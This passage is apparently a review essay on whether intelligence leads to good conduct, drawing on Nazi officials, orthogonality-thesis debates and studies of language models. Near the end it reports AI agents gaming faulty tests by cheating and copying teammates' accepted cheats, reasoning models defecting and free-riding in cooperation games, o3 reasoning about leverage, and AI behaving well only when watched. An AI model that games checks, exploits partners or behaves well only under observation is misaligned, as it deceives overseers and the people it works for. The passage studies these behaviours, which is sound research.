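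The figures from Wannsee and Nuremberg include only people who had risen to the top and stayed there, so they don't give the share of graduates among all officials, which statisticians call the base rate. To find out whether education made a difference, a historian would have to compare officials of the same rank who had the opportunity to take part in Nazi crimes, and see whether the graduates refused more or less often than the non-graduates.

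Examples of admirable people also need to be compared with a base rate. Clarkson and Huber were both highly educated, but so were many of the people who opposed them. Aaronson's remark that very few great scientists supported the Nazis needs the same comparison, since many of Germany's best scientists were Jewish and could not have joined. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic supporters.

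The figures show that a good education does not reliably prevent people from taking part in mass murder. A few well-documented cases are enough to show this, regardless of how the men came to be in charge. But we can't tell from the figures whether education made people slightly more or less likely to take part.

### Voters and rescuers

Elections before 1933 show support for the Nazis among a broader group of Germans, who did not yet have to please a dictatorship. Because the ballot was secret, researchers compare districts rather than individual voters. Richard Hamilton found in 1982 that in large cities, their support tended to be highest in wealthy districts, where education was also higher. But nationally, religion mattered more than class. Jürgen Falter estimated that in July 1932 Protestants were more than twice as likely as Catholics to vote for the party.

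University students turned to the Nazis early. The party's student league took control of the national student union in 1931, when the party had won only 18 per cent of the vote in the latest national election. Students at the time were mostly young men from middle-class families who were worried about finding work, so their support does not show that studying attracted them to Hitler. But many universities did teach them nationalist and antisemitic ideas. In Germany, as in the American research on college and political opinion, the effect of education probably depended on what the people around a student believed.

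In a 1986 study, Nechama Tec found that neither class nor education predicted which Christians in Poland would help Jews hide from the Nazis. The rescuers tended to be independent-minded and already in the habit of helping people in need.

In a study published in 1988, Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed more than 400 rescuers and 126 people who had not rescued anyone. Rescuers were more likely to feel responsible for people outside their own group. They also remembered their parents hitting them less and more often explaining why something was wrong. Moral reasoning may therefore have mattered through parents' explanations to their children, which don't require a degree. But the interviews took place some forty years after the events, and people who know they acted well may remember their parents more kindly.

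Opportunity also mattered. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the Oliners' data in 2000 and found that people were much more likely to help if somebody asked them to. Whatever their education, someone with a spare room and a Jewish neighbour asking for shelter faced a different decision from someone who never met a refugee.

### Murder out of conviction

Most of the organisers do not seem to have been psychopaths. Jasch and Kreutzmüller describe the men at Wannsee as outwardly ordinary. The men who did the shooting often found it hard to bear. Earl writes in *The Nuremberg SS-Einsatzgruppen Trial, 1945-1958* that some could shoot women and children only when drunk, and others had nervous breakdowns, although they had no great moral objection in theory. Otto Ohlendorf, one of the commanders, made his men fire together from a distance so that each would feel less responsible. Heinrich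 Himmler, the head of the SS, sought a method that would be easier on the killers, which led to the use of gas vans.

Many Nazi leaders thought they were doing their duty. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the Reich Security Main Office, said that history would not forgive them if they failed in that duty by being "too objective and too humane". He was asking his men to resist compassion as other people resist greed, an appeal that people with no moral concern would not have needed.

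Ambition was also a motive. According to Jasch and Kreutzmüller, five of the men at Wannsee joined the party after it came to power to further their careers. Arndt notes that jobs for graduates were scarce in the early 1930s and that the new regime offered them quick promotion. An ambitious lawyer could advance his career while acting on his beliefs, much as Clarkson could.

The officials Wildt studied were more dangerous because of their abilities. They researched their supposed enemies, reorganised their offices as the war changed and devised new methods of killing, but they did not use the same abilities to question what they were doing. Under their ideology, scepticism and academic detachment were weaknesses. The ideology also rested on false factual claims, such as that Jews had started the war, and the regime had silenced the people who could have publicly disputed them. British planters,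 by contrast, had to answer their critics in Parliament and the press. This fits Anderson's view that open challenge corrects biases that people do not correct when they reason privately, but Britain and Nazi Germany differed in so many ways that these two cases cannot establish it.

After the war, many of the leaders Wildt studied returned to ordinary careers. Hans Rössner, who had worked to remove Jewish influence from German literature, became a director at a publishing house, where he worked with the Jewish philosopher Hannah Arendt, who never found out about his past. Wildt does not think such men had become democrats. They were as intelligent and well educated as before, but they no longer worked for an institution that let them act on their beliefs.

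## What human evidence can and cannot show about artificial minds

People who disagree about AI often draw on the same history. Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), counts the defeat of Nazi Germany among his best reasons for optimism, while others point to the educated men who served the regime. Both sides assume that human history shows what to expect from machines.

Aaronson grants that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could care about nothing except making paperclips. But he rejects the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, according to which high intelligence gives no reason to expect good goals. He argues that anyone who accepts this version must think education only helps people get what they already want. They would then have to favor education for people who share their values and ignorance for everyone else. Aaronson believes that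 education has also improved people's goals, for example by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. He therefore proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", that high intelligence can exist without good goals but that separating the two normally takes some effort.

However, someone can consistently believe that education improves people but might not improve a machine. A film about factory farms can change what a student buys if she already cares about animal suffering, as most students do. A machine that didn't care about it could learn every fact in the film and use them to run a factory farm. Aaronson's argument applies to an AI only if it starts with some concern that education can build on.

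It is also uncertain how much education improves people's goals. A commenter on the online essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* was surprised that academics believed college makes students more ethical, and thought the idea worth testing. The Riverside experiments on meat ethics found only a small effect, and longer schooling may reduce crime without changing what people want.

Aaronson calls the Second World War a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks the more moral side won partly because it attracted smarter and more thoughtful people, and that most Nazi professors were second-rate. But the persecution of Jews had left many great scientists no choice of side, and the Soviet Union, which did much of the fighting for the Allies, was also a dictatorship.

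In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong draws the opposite lesson from scientists. Some, like Darwin, were humane, and others, like Newton, were vindictive. A few did great harm, such as Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed three people with bombs, and Shirō Ishii, who ran lethal experiments on prisoners for the Japanese army. Armstrong adds that few scientists have been in a position to do real evil, so a lack of opportunity may partly explain why there are so few examples. Muehlhauser and Helm open a paper on AI with a remark they credit to Theodore Roosevelt, that educating someone's mind but not their morals produces a menace to society.

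### What one counterexample proves

Kaczynski's case shows that being as intelligent as he was does not guarantee good behavior. But one case cannot refute the claim that intelligent people usually behave better than others, just as one heavy smoker who lives to 95 does not show that smoking is safe.

Suppose that ability and good conduct had a correlation of 0.2 and that both followed a bell curve. Among people two standard deviations above average in ability, about 66 in 100 would behave better than average. About 7 in 1,000 would be at least two standard deviations below average in conduct, compared with 23 in 1,000 of the whole population. A writer could therefore find many examples of very able people who behaved terribly, even though very able people would behave better on average than others.

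Someone who thinks that sufficient intelligence guarantees morality can also reply that no human has been intelligent enough. The leading Nazis tried at Nuremberg were intelligent for human beings, but the guarantee may require far more intelligence than that. If so, Kaczynski's crimes are not evidence against the claim, but no human example can support it either, including Einstein.

Armstrong argues that if any human has ever had a certain goal, then people who can build a human-level AI could build one with a similar goal, in the simplest case by copying that person's brain in software. If he is right, a single murderer is evidence that an equally murderous AI is possible, but not that one is likely.

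Armstrong imagines an AI above the human level that accurately predicts the results of any action. Someone could connect it to a simpler machine that uses it to find the action that would produce the most paperclips, then carries that action out. Together they would make a highly capable paperclip maker. The predicting AI might have moral objections and refuse to answer, but then its goals, rather than its skill at prediction, would protect people.

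Armstrong defends only the claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, and admits his arguments do not prove it for every agent people could build. He says the thesis is useful in practice mainly as a warning to designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Aaronson could accept that warning, since he also thinks a paperclip maker is possible. They disagree more about how easily a capable AI would end up with bad goals, and examples of individual people cannot settle that.

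### Why the line cannot be extended

A correlation might seem more useful, because it describes what usually happens. With a correlation of 0.2, a person's expected conduct is 0.2 times their ability, when both are measured in standard deviations from the average. Someone with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, would be expected to be 0.4 above average in conduct. By the same formula, a machine twenty standard deviations above average in ability would be 4 above average in conduct, better than all but about 3 people in 100,000.

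But there is no evidence about anyone at twenty. If IQ follows a bell curve, the most able person among eight billion would be only about 6.3 standard deviations above average. The formula could be accurate for everyone who has ever taken a test and still be wrong further out. Here are two formulas for conduct, where *a* is ability in standard deviations:

| Ability | 0.2*a* | 0.2*a* − 0.001*a*³ |
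|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.199 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.573 |
| 20 | 4.0 | −4.0 |

No study of human conduct is precise enough to tell the two formulas apart among people. At a value of twenty, however, the first predicts extremely good conduct and the second extremely bad conduct. Nothing suggests that the second formula is true, but the human data can't rule it out.

The expected conduct of 0.4 for people who score 130 on an IQ test would not apply to a machine with the same score, because it is an average for people, who differ in ability but are alike in many other ways. It also can't be used to predict how a person's conduct would change if someone made them more intelligent, because a confounder such as family background may have produced the correlation.

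A similar problem affects arguments that combine several tendencies. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, another online essay, argues that intelligence tends to produce true beliefs, including true moral beliefs if there are any. It adds that moral beliefs tend to shape goals, and concludes that a superintelligence would probably be moral. One commenter replied that these tendencies may be weak and that other factors may work against them.

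The arithmetic supports the commenter. Suppose that intelligence correlates at 0.5 with true moral beliefs, those beliefs at 0.5 with good goals, and good goals at 0.5 with good conduct. If nothing else connects them, intelligence and conduct correlate at only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13. If other things connect them, the correlation can even be negative. Two quantities that each correlate at 0.5 with a third can correlate with each other at anywhere from -0.5 to 1.

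### Ability, motives and enforcement

We can write an agent's conduct as a function of its ability, its motives, and how well others can detect and punish what it does:

conduct = f(ability, motives, enforcement).

Studies of people mostly compare those with different levels of ability, but whose motives and exposure to enforcement stay within the human range. Nearly all of them had a childhood, feel some sympathy and shame, depend on other people and can go to prison. An AI might differ from people in all of these ways at once.

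A simple rule shows why that matters. Suppose an agent steals when

G > pL + wH,

where G is what it gains compared with acting honestly, p is the chance of punishment, L is what punishment would cost it, H is the harm to the victims, and w is the weight it gives that harm. In the examples below, the gain is $10,000, punishment costs $100,000 and the victims lose $12,000, including the cost of sorting out their accounts.

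| Agent | Chance of punishment | Weight on harm | Total cost to the agent | Steals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bookkeeper | 20% | 0 | $20,000 | No |
| Cleverer bookkeeper | 5% | 0 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Cleverer bookkeeper with some concern | 5% | 0.5 | $11,000 | No |
| AI that nobody can punish, with the same concern | 0% | 0.5 | $6,000 | Yes |
| AI that nobody can punish, with full concern | 0% | 1 | $12,000 | No |

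The moderate concern that keeps the clever bookkeeper honest is not enough for the AI, because fear of punishment provided nearly half of the bookkeeper's incentive to be honest. An AI's gains and losses need not resemble money, but if nobody can punish it, its conduct depends entirely on what it wants.

Ability can also make people more honest, because more capable people can often earn more through honest work. That gives little reason to expect greater ability to make an AI more honest if it earns no wages and has no career to lose.

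Cooperation depends on power in a similar way. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma at Warwick, cooperation could last if the chance of another round was at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 0.08, where 25 is what a player got in each round after cooperation broke down. If one player is capable enough to get 46 by itself instead, its threshold rises to (50 − 48)/(50 − 46), or 0.5. If it can get 48 by itself, the threshold is 1, and a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in any game that might end.

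Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which intelligence might lead to moral behaviour. An agent might behave well because doing so benefits it, because it has acquired a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it comes to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that none of these is likely to make a highly intelligent AI behave well unless its designers deliberately bring it about. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports Fox's point that the first reason holds only if others can monitor, punish and reward the agent, which humans might not be able to do with a superintelligence.

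At present, though, developers can monitor an AI much more closely than an employer can monitor a bookkeeper. They can record what it does, put copies of it through thousands of tests and retrain it if they dislike the results. This should make good behaviour more likely where developers are watching. It also makes that behaviour weaker evidence of good motives, since the AI may behave well only because it is being watched.

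Differences in motive can also count in favour of AI. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that the desire to dominate is related more to testosterone than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. *The Selfish Machine* argues that even intelligent aliens might share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power, because they too would probably come from natural selection, which is ruthlessly competitive. Developers design and train AI, so it need not have these vices, and the crimes of ambitious or resentful people are a poor guide to how often it would do wrong.

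But an AI could seek power without desiring it for its own sake. Armstrong notes that more power would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. A machine built to prove theorems, for example, might try to acquire more computers so that it could prove more theorems, regardless of who else needed the computers.

### Whether an AI would revise its goals

People sometimes give up a goal because they come to think it is wrong. Dung considers an argument by Vincent Müller and a co-author that a superintelligence should be able to do the same. They argue that if a person can see that making paperclips is a poor purpose in life, a much better reasoner should see it too. Dung also discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other. If so, an AI that developed great general ability would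 normally acquire moral ability along the way.

Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be the best moral reasoner in the world. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to act on its moral conclusions and usually has a good reason not to change its goal. Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win. He has a reason to keep wanting that, because if he stopped, he might join the opposing team and make his current team less likely to win.

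This is a good reply to Müller, because being able to question a goal is different from wanting to. It is less effective against Railton, who suggests that a capable mind would both recognise moral considerations and respond to them. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, but psychopathy is almost unrelated to general intelligence.

Dung also has to explain why people change their goals so often. One of his answers is that a final goal in an AI may be more like hunger, which people don't reason themselves out of. A hunger striker refuses food for a cause but still feels hungry. His other answer is that many AI systems learn by trial and error to maximise a reward their developers choose. That reward can be almost anything, and the system will become skilled at getting it. Some game-playing programs learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing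 the game as intended, and their behaviour did not become more sensible as they became more skilled.

Dung concludes that intelligence and goals may be independent in AI even if they are not in people. He leaves open whether developers could use every kind of reward to train a system with very broad abilities, since a game score, for example, may be too narrow to teach it about the rest of the world. Aaronson questions whether powerful AIs will have one fixed goal. One could say that ChatGPT's goal is to be helpful, to predict the next piece of text, or neither. An AI with several vague or changeable goals would have less reason to protect any one of them, and so might change its mind as people do.

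Kant's view would give more reason for optimism, because if a fully rational agent must be moral and rationality grows with intelligence, then far more intelligent machines would also be more moral. But Kant meant much more by reason than skill at planning, so a machine might get better at planning without becoming more rational in his sense. A post from Oxford University Press (2015) argues for Hume's side. Programmers might create superintelligence while trying to win wars, trade shares, play chess or comfort lonely people, and it would be surprising if all the results had the same goals. Even if Kant was right, the post adds, his conclusion would apply only to agents with conscious goals and plans, and a machine might be extremely effective without being such an agent.

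### Whether more reflection would bring agreement

Human disagreement may understate how much better reasoners would agree. People have only a few decades to think about moral questions, have a stake in the answers, and judge a dilemma about a runaway boxcar differently depending on the order in which they read the cases. Bostrom has compared the best philosophers to dogs that can just barely walk on their hind legs. A philosopher who works on ethics for 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours. A thousand copies of an equally able AI, working at human speed without a break, could do as much work in less than four days. They might also correct factual mistakes that cause people to disagree.

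But people may also agree more than other minds would. Almost everyone can feel pain, loves somebody and needs other people's help. Reasoners who didn't share these traits might start much further apart than a consequentialist and a Kantian do. Two machines that started with opposite concerns could both reason without mistakes and never agree.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to hold accurate moral views and act on them if they had superintelligent advisers. They doubt it, partly because people's present agreement may not last. Almost everyone values health and wealth, for example, but these are useful for many different purposes. Someone who wants people to have as much pleasure as possible and someone who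 wants them to get what they want can both support a new hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to put everyone in permanent bliss, and the second would consider that a waste of people's lives.

Pressure to conform also makes people look more alike. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the federal government, announced that God wanted the practice to end. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. An AI that did not depend on the goodwill of those around it would have less reason to adopt their views.

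They also suggest that people may agree only because they have not reflected for long, and that their views could move further apart with more thought. If two people started together and each took one-metre steps in random directions, they would typically be about 4.5 metres apart after ten steps and 45 metres apart after a thousand. Reflection might instead draw people towards the truth. If each round of thinking halved a person's distance from the right answer, two people's views would be about a thousand times closer after ten rounds. Philosophers' views changed too little between 2009 and 2020 to show whether longer reflection moves people apart or together.

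Even good moral advice might not change what people do. The Forethought essay describes someone who buys their partner a birthday present despite suspecting that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer put the partner ahead of strangers. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them alien. A machine that discovered and acted on them could be perfectly moral and still do things that nearly everyone would hate. If there are no such truths, there is little reason to expect people who start with different values and different ideas of how to reflect to end up agreeing.

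People have come to agree on some moral questions, but this evidence makes that a weaker reason to expect superintelligent reasoners to agree. It does not show that they would disagree.

### Training on human writing

Evidence about people is more relevant to language models, the systems behind chatbots, than it would be to a machine that had learned only to play chess. Developers first train language models to predict text, most of it written by people, including philosophy, court judgments, apologies and letters to sick friends. To predict it well, a model has to learn a great deal about what people value and how they argue. By contrast, the minds imagined in arguments about paperclip makers usually have nothing human in their background.

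The evidence is still more relevant to a model's knowledge than to its behavior. The same training text contains confidence tricks and Nazi speeches, and a model can predict a murderer's next sentence without having any tendency to murder. Training on descriptions of childhood also does not give a model the experience of having had one.

Developers then shape the model's character, for example by training it towards answers that people prefer, and so choose some of the motives in the function above. Parents and teachers try to do the same with children, but developers can also compare many versions of a model and keep the one they like best. An AI might therefore become much kinder than people of similar ability, but it might also become worse if its developers want something harmful or reward the wrong behaviour by mistake. Myers and Everett warn that training on people's preferences produces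 behaviour people approve of, which may not amount to real concern for their welfare.

Agreement between models is also less informative when they learned from similar text and similar human ratings, just as agreement between countries' laws is less informative when the countries copied one another. If ten such models condemn torture, they may have learned to do so from people who condemn it, rather than each working out that torture is wrong. Tests of the models themselves are a better guide to how they behave than any comparison with people.

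### Why people expect clever machines to be good

People also tend to infer good motives from intelligence when they imagine an agent becoming more intelligent. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants, mostly British, and registered their plans for all nine in advance. In some studies, participants read about a man or an AI of very low intelligence and rated the man or the AI. They then read that a pill, or an advance in machine learning, had raised that intelligence to a superhuman level, and gave their ratings again.

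People thought the change would make both the AI and the man more moral. In one study, the increase in perceived moral motivation was about twice as large for the AI (1.07 standard deviations) as for the man (0.56). But in another study, 365 people directly estimated how much the breakthrough would change each trait, and they expected about the same improvement in moral motivation for both. So the results do not consistently show that people make this inference more readily about machines than about humans.

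Participants in that last study also expected the breakthrough to make the man and the AI more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations are compatible because a more capable agent could do more harm if its motives turned out to be bad. Across the nine studies, greater intelligence sometimes made an AI seem more dangerous, sometimes less, and sometimes made no difference.

Myers and Everett think people may be roughly right about current AI systems for the wrong reason. People who credit intelligence for what safety training has achieved may see less need for that training. They could also be badly wrong about a capable model whose developers had cut the training to save money or released it without any.

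However, these studies do not show that people think intelligence guarantees morality. Participants knew little about the AI except how intelligent it was, so even someone who believed the two were only weakly linked would rate a more intelligent AI higher. The AI was also imaginary, and nobody had to trust it with money or a medical decision.

The table below rates how strongly the main findings about people support conclusions about AI.

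| Finding about people | What it supports about AI | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Some intelligent, educated people organised mass murder | High intelligence, at least at the human level, does not guarantee good conduct | Strongly |
| Psychopathy has almost no link with IQ | Ability and concern for others can vary separately | Moderately |
| Ethicists behave about as well as other professors | Skill at moral reasoning may not improve conduct | Moderately |
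| High scorers cooperated more in long games but not in short ones | Capable AIs may cooperate only while it pays them | Moderately |
| Abler and better-schooled people commit less crime | More capable AIs will behave better | Very weakly, because wages and punishment explain much of the human result |
| A class on meat slightly changed what students bought | Moral arguments can influence an AI that already has suitable concerns | Weakly |
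| Philosophers remain divided over moral theory | Superintelligent reasoners would remain divided too | Weakly, because they might reason much better and for much longer |
| Most countries have abolished the death penalty and all have outlawed slavery | AIs would reach the same moral views by themselves | Very weakly, because countries influenced one another and people share many needs |
| People expect a more intelligent AI to have better motives | The public may trust capable AIs too readily | Moderately, though it is no evidence about the AIs' actual motives |

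## Whether more capable AI models agree more or behave better

Researchers have started to ask language models the questions that psychologists and philosophers ask people, and to record what the models do when they can cooperate, cheat or lie. Models are in some ways easier to study than people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times, or change its training and ask again.

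### Whether models' preferences become more alike

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, so that a habit of picking the first option would not be mistaken for a preference.

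They then gave each outcome a score, called a utility, with an average μ and a spread σ. In their formula, the chance that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If x scores one point more than y and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. Such scores fit a model's choices well only if the choices are coherent. No scores fit a model that prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10, and $10 to a kayak.

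Models that did better on a general knowledge exam had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a loop like the one with the kayak. More capable models also had more similar scores, a pattern Mazeika and colleagues call "utility convergence".

Some of this convergence may appear only because the models' answers become steadier, which reduces the noise in their scores. Suppose the true preferences of two models correlate at 0.8. If half of the variation in each model's scores is noise, the measured correlation will be only 0.4. If noise falls to 5% of the variation, the measured correlation will rise to 0.76, even though the models' true preferences are no more alike.

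The shared preferences were also not always moral. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were, however, more averse to gaining power by force.

These models only stated their preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and again found that more capable models chose more coherently. But how much the models agreed depended on what they were choosing. The rankings of a typical pair of models correlated at 0.79 for types of question to answer, and at between 0.5 and 0.6 for kinds of paid work. With free time and a set of tools, the models did quite different things. Some drew mathematical patterns, and one read astronomy news.

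A coherent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Wang et al., 2026) found consistent preferences in seven newer models, but using those preferences as incentives did not reliably improve the models' work.

### Moral judgments across model families

On some tests, models from different developers give almost identical moral advice. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten American and Chinese models on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, offering them four possible actions at a time. Each action reflected a different value, such as benevolence, security or tradition. For every pair of models, the share of choices that went to each value correlated at 0.99 or more. Among 47 American participants, the correlations between pairs ranged from -0.79 to 0.98.

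This comparison exaggerates how much more alike the models are than people. Two models can choose benevolence equally often but in different cases. Each person also answered only about a hundred questions, while most of the models answered 15,000, so chance affected people's results much more. The average human result correlated with the average model result at 0.99, which suggests the models mostly gave advice ordinary people would find sensible.

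Larger models also come closer to human opinion on life-and-death dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The distance between a model's choices and people's was proportional to model size to the power of -0.10, so it was about a fifth smaller for a model ten times as large.

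Other tests show more disagreement. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models differed from one another and from a representative American sample in how much they relied on foundations such as care and loyalty. These differences grew as models became more capable. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found no sign that leading models were more alike than physicians are in the values behind their clinical decisions.

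The wording of a question can also create or hide agreement. An earlier study suggested that OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were more utilitarian than its other models. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the test with better wording. All four models gave the utilitarian answer to the trolley problem, and GPT-4o did so at least 99 per cent of the time. Philosophers are much more divided than the models over whether to turn the trolley.

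If models came to agree by thinking about morality, shared values should emerge as they reflect. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Three values appeared in most runs of every model, but they were already in the first version of the instructions. Rewriting instructions is a very limited kind of reflection, so this is only weak evidence about what longer moral inquiry would do.

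### Why agreement between models is weak evidence of moral truth

Suppose an act is equally likely to be wrong or not, and ten judges each have a 70 per cent chance of judging it correctly. If they judge independently and all call it wrong, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1. If nine of them copy the tenth, the odds are only 7 to 3.

Today's models are closer to the judges who copy, because they learned from similar text and similar human ratings. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the overlapping text explains the convergence they found, but they did not test this. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values of highly capable models were similar across families but shifted from one release to the next. Those shifts are easier to explain by changes in training than by models discovering moral truths.

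Models also agree on questions that have no correct answer. When Wang and colleagues let 20 models write essays on any subject, 84 per cent of the 400 essays had a contemplative tone, and memory was the most common subject. This doesn't show that memory is the best subject for an essay, and whatever made the essays alike could have made the models' moral opinions alike too.

A model can agree with people and still be wrong. A model trained on the writings of 1650, for example, might have matched educated opinion more closely by accepting slavery. Models may also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three leading models matched the majority of human judges on about 88 per cent of moral cases, roughly as often as the judges agreed with each other. But the models tended to cite different moral grounds, so they might disagree with people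 on unfamiliar cases.

### Moral reasoning compared with that of experts

Models can now list the moral considerations in a case about as well as professional philosophers. Earlier researchers had scored models' essays on moral dilemmas against philosophers' lists of points that a good analysis should cover, and the results were unimpressive. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) thought this unfair because the philosophers had not been asked to write essays, so they had models write lists for the same dilemmas.

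| Models | Philosophers' points covered in lists (%) | Score for essays (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models | 84–89 | 68–72 |
| Four much smaller models | 81–86 | 54–58 |

The small models were almost as good as the leading ones at identifying what was relevant, but used it much less in their essays. In a further comparison, the philosophers' lists missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models' lists missed of the philosophers'. However, an AI judge decided which points matched, and a longer list is more likely to cover someone else's points.

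*Discerning What Matters* (2025) found that AI models reasoned about as well as people when a story made its moral features obvious, but much worse when they had to pick those features out from other details. Professional philosophers did no better than laypeople on any part of that test. Zhu and Lazar cite research in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

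Like ethicists, models do not consistently follow the values they claim to hold. Huang and colleagues gave models and people both the dilemmas and a standard questionnaire about their values. The correlation between the values they claimed and the values they chose in the dilemmas was only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. The dilemmas tested only what they would advise, which is easier than acting on that advice.

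### Cooperation in economic games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models in six economic games. Three of the games tested cooperation. The first was the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone who has no say. The second was a prisoner's dilemma played once. The third was the public goods game, in which four players can each put money into a fund that is doubled and divided equally among them. A player who contributes alone gets back only half of what they put in, but if everyone contributes, everyone doubles their money.

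Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times. The arrows run from the ordinary model to the reasoning one:

| Models | Share given in dictator game (%) | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma (%) | Cooperated in public goods game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
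| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps. With 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent. However, GPT-4o had written the steps, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". The experiment therefore partly tested which goals GPT-4o assigns to a careful player.

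The reasoning models also did badly as a group. When four copies of o1 played ten rounds of the public goods game, they cooperated about 20 per cent of the time and earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for four copies of GPT-4o. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. At Warwick, the more able people learned to cooperate when a game was likely to continue. The models were told only that future interactions were uncertain, which gave less reason to expect that cooperating would earn more.

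*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such results. It found preliminary evidence that reasoning models are better at distinguishing dilemmas that look similar but reward different strategies. A model may defect because it recognises that the game rewards defection. But some models withhold help even when they would lose nothing by giving it. According to *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 often wrote in its private reasoning about using information as leverage.

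Among later models, the more capable ones are not consistently more selfish. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were about as good as one another at competing and coordinating, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive generations, cooperation fell in OpenAI's small models and rose in Google's. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

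In the last round of a ten-round game, the partner can no longer retaliate, so a model that cooperates only for its own gain has no reason to continue. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro had cooperated more than half the time until then, but never cooperated in the last round. Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may not reason about the end of the game in this way.

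How often a model cooperates also depends heavily on the set-up. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 per cent of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but only 8 per cent of the time in Affonso's games.

### How cheating spreads between agents

A model that keeps its points in a game harms nobody, so tasks that explicitly forbid cheating are a better test of conduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave programming problems to AI agents, which are models that use tools and act with little supervision. Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit code that failed or report the fault.

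Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7 per cent of the Luna agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could see their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. A teammate's warning in the team chat worked well if it came before the check had accepted a cheat, but 82 per cent of agents still cheated if it came afterwards.

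Capability cannot explain these differences, because the agents were copies of the same model. They may have conformed to their teammates, as ethicists perhaps do to their colleagues. They may also have thought that cheating was allowed if the system accepted the code. One sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 agents working alone cheat.

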